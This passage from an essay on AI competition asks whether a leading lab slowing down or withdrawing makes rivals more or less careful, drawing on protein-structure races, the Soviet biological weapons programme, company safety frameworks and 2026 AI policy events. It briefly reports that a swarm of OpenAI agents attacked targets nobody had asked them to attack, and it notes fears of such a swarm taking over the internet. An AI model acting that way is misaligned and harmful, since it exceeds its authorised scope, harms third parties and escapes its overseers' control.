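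Researchers would need to record both the second player's choices and how often races ended in a setback, because in the lead-gap model a withdrawal can raise the risk even when the follower takes more care.

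## What real races show

### Scientists racing to publish first

Outside of experiments, some of the best measurements of rivalry and corner-cutting come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) start from the trade-off that spending longer on a project improves it but gives rivals more time to publish first. Scientists with more rivals should therefore finish sooner and do worse work, and quality should fall most for the most promising proteins because they attract the most competition.

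Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive where researchers worldwide have deposited structures since 1971. Each structure has several technical quality scores, including resolution, which measures how fine a detail the experimental data can show. Researchers can't manipulate this score. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. These dates show which teams were working on the same protein at the same time. To estimate how promising a protein looked, Hill and Stein predicted its citations from facts available before the work began, such as the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

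They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones were four percentage points more likely to be the object of a race, an increase of 60%. Teams finished the promising structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, the average promising structure is worse than roughly three quarters of the unpromising ones.

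Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity barely changed the results, but a stronger check is to compare them with results from scientists who weren't racing. Structural-genomics groups receive US federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply with promise in these groups, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The comparison assumes that promising proteins are equally hard for both kinds of scientist, which would be wrong if the structural-genomics groups picked the easier ones.

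Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers from several fields took part, and those who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the study's closest test of what happens when pressure eases, because only the belief about rivals changed. The result supports the view that followers take more care when they are less rushed. But the researchers were describing what they would do, and people may be more candid or more careful in a survey than at work.

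None of these comparisons involves a leader who stops. Structural biologists work in secret, so a team rarely knows whether it is ahead. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists choose which projects to enter, and more of them enter the promising ones. If a leading team publicly gave up a promising protein, other teams might start work on it and restore some of the competition. Hill and Stein don't examine that case, but it resembles the worry that a leader's withdrawal gives rivals a better chance of winning.

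The prize in these races is fairly modest. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations than the winners. In a 2023 draft of that study, they estimated that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and they stressed that the contests are not winner-take-all. If a prize this modest makes people skip checks, a much larger prize in AI could have a stronger effect.

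On the other hand, biologists who cut corners have little to fear. Another team can redo a typical structure for about $120,000, and later work recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $2.3–6.6 billion in total since 1971. AI developers might not get a second attempt after a disaster, so those who take that danger seriously have a reason to be careful that the biologists lack.

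### The United States gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the American stockpile destroyed and limited further work to defensive research, such as vaccines. This was a withdrawal, in the sense used here, by a leading state in a military competition. The defensive research is roughly comparable to the narrow systems that an AI leader might keep.

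*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) traced the US decision to renounce biological weapons to officials and scientists who thought the weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal. They also feared that an American programme would encourage poorer states to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

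The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a second phase that began in the early 1970s, around the time diplomats were completing the treaty. The Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, to apply new genetic methods to weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

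Many people in the programme didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a deception. He changed his mind only after he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints that it still had a secret programme.

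Scientists also had their own reasons to promote the weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, argued to the leadership that the country lagged in molecular biology and that the field could produce new kinds of weapons. Military money would also help rebuild a discipline that the Soviet state had badly damaged by suppressing genetics under Stalin. Ovchinnikov could have made the same case if the American programme had continued. Because most of the relevant Soviet archives remain closed, historians can't say how much each motive mattered to the men who decided.

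The growth of the Soviet programme after 1969 therefore doesn't show that the American withdrawal caused it, but it does show why a withdrawal may fail to relieve the pressure on a follower. A state that thinks its rival is still working in secret has as much reason to hurry as before, and perhaps more, since it can no longer see what the rival is doing. Soviet disbelief in the withdrawal also makes it less likely that the leaders expanded the programme because they saw a chance at a monopoly. They could hardly have counted on one if they thought the Americans were hiding a programme.

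The withdrawal also did little to keep know-how from Soviet weapons scientists, who could still read the advances in genetics that American and other Western biologists published. An AI company that gave up general AI but kept publishing widely useful training methods would give its followers a similar source of know-how.

The case is weaker evidence of how careful the follower was. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Alibek blamed workers who had failed to replace a filter. This was a safety lapse, but it isn't evidence that the plant would have been better run if the United States had stayed in the competition.

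An AI race would also differ from the biological weapons case in its prize. Building a biological weapon first did not stop other states from building one, so the Soviet Union could not win by finishing first. The United States gave up a weapon it hardly wanted and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI leader that stopped would give up a far more valuable project, so rivals might find its decision easier to believe.

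Verification might be easier as well. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, while the largest AI training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing, which would be harder if a company kept large data centres for its narrow systems.

### What AI companies have said they would do

The Soviet leaders kept their response to the American decision secret for two decades. By contrast, some AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out in advance which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks make the safeguards depend partly on what the company's rivals do.

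| Date of the version | Company | If rivals do this | The company may do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting some of its own |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "Adjust" its requirements |
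| February 2026 | Anthropic | Come close to its level of capability | Go ahead where it would otherwise delay |

Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that once a rival had created the danger, its own systems would add little to it. The company said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind argued that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. Both arguments resemble the reasoning of a follower facing a racing leader in the two-state game by Roussel and colleagues.

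Under its clause, OpenAI would lower a safeguard only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival that prompted the change. A company that keeps to this last condition can never be the least careful developer in the race, but it can still lower its safeguards almost to the least careful developer's level.

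These clauses are unusually direct evidence because they concern safeguards themselves, whereas most of the models and much of the historical record concern speed. The clauses make safeguards strategic complements, at least when safeguards are being reduced, since if one developer becomes less careful, the others may too. None of the clauses in the table commits a company to add safeguards when a rival becomes more careful. The clauses are statements of intent, and a company under pressure might do more or less than it has written.

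The clauses suggest that followers would respond differently if a careful leader slowed down than if it withdrew. A careful leader that slows down but stays in the race gives the others no excuse to lower their safeguards. If it leaves, the remaining companies will compare themselves with one another, and a single careless developer among them is enough to trigger the others' clauses. If Anthropic were second and the leader left, Anthropic would be in front, and its 2026 rule would call for it to delay if its lead over the next company was large enough.

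In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also indicated that they gave little weight to one company stopping alone. Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). It conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but expected this mostly to give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. Judging by these statements, neither company would have felt obliged to follow a rival that stopped alone.

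### The call to slow down in September 2026

Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace and offered to take a first step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

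The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Anthropic's own policy contains the same condition, applied to companies instead of countries.

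*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies replied within hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too and didn't need to wait for legislation.

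OpenAI promised to match a safety measure within days of its close rival Anthropic announcing it, which looks like a case of strategic complements. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. The agents in the incident were its own, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about AI, and Congress was 51 days from an election. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. All the companies faced that threat at once, so they might all have acted even if Anthropic had said nothing.

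Matching the measure also required little or no slowdown. A company can give evaluators a desk and a company laptop, and they may discover unsafe practices, but it can still train its next model on schedule. The replies that Berkowitz quotes contain no commitment to a slower schedule. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal had been a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt.

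Altman announced in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. This might reduce investor pressure to move fast. But he gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the decision can't have been a response to it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as inviting the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

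The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. It could still make companies more careful without slowing them down if the audits expose weak safeguards. That would help counter the clauses in the safety frameworks, because a company that can see its rivals' safeguards has less reason to suspect that they are worse than its own.

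The accord is weak evidence about followers, though. All six companies signed together, each knowing that the others were making the same commitments. This shows that rivals will accept common rules that slow them down only a little, but not how any of them would respond to one company acting alone.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic gave up some speed by briefly pausing one part of its work, as its chief executive disclosed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company will also slow later development by waiting 14 days after training each model that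 advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones.

Rivals have had almost no time to respond. Before the announcement, they could at most have guessed at the delay, and a slowdown they don't know about can't relieve the pressure on them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, restraint depends on how soon each firm can see what the other is doing.

A rival might change little even if it reacts exactly as theory predicts. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Gan's contest model, if one of three evenly matched labs finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning falls from 33% to 31%, and each rival's rises to between 34% and 35%. A gain that small would give a rival little reason to change its plans. If the other companies carry on as before, that will therefore be weak evidence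 of what they would do if Anthropic stopped for a year or left the race.

If several developers are within a few months of each other and any one of them withdraws, the rest remain almost as close together as before, so the pressure to cut corners could continue with a different company in the lead.

### Does a leader pull others upwards?

Amodei believes a careful leader improves its rivals' behaviour by staying in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and match its practices to compete for staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

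This is the kind of imitation that evolutionary models describe, with a concrete reward for being careful. It also passes safety know-how from the leader to its followers, and some of that benefit would be lost if the leader stopped building general systems. However, the evidence is one executive's recollection, and he has a stake in the conclusion. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and companies can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

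Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate, and also to race towards superintelligence. He adds that recruits may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

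Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks a company still has some of this influence when it is not in first place. On that view, a careful leader could ease off and keep some of its influence over the others' safeguards, as long as it remained a serious competitor for the same researchers and customers.

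A withdrawal by Anthropic would test this influence much more severely. Amodei says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If it then made only narrow systems, it could still publish safety research and warn governments, but researchers who wanted to work on general AI would no longer choose between Anthropic and its rivals. The rivals would therefore lose one of their reasons to match its safeguards just when Anthropic had concluded that the danger was greatest.
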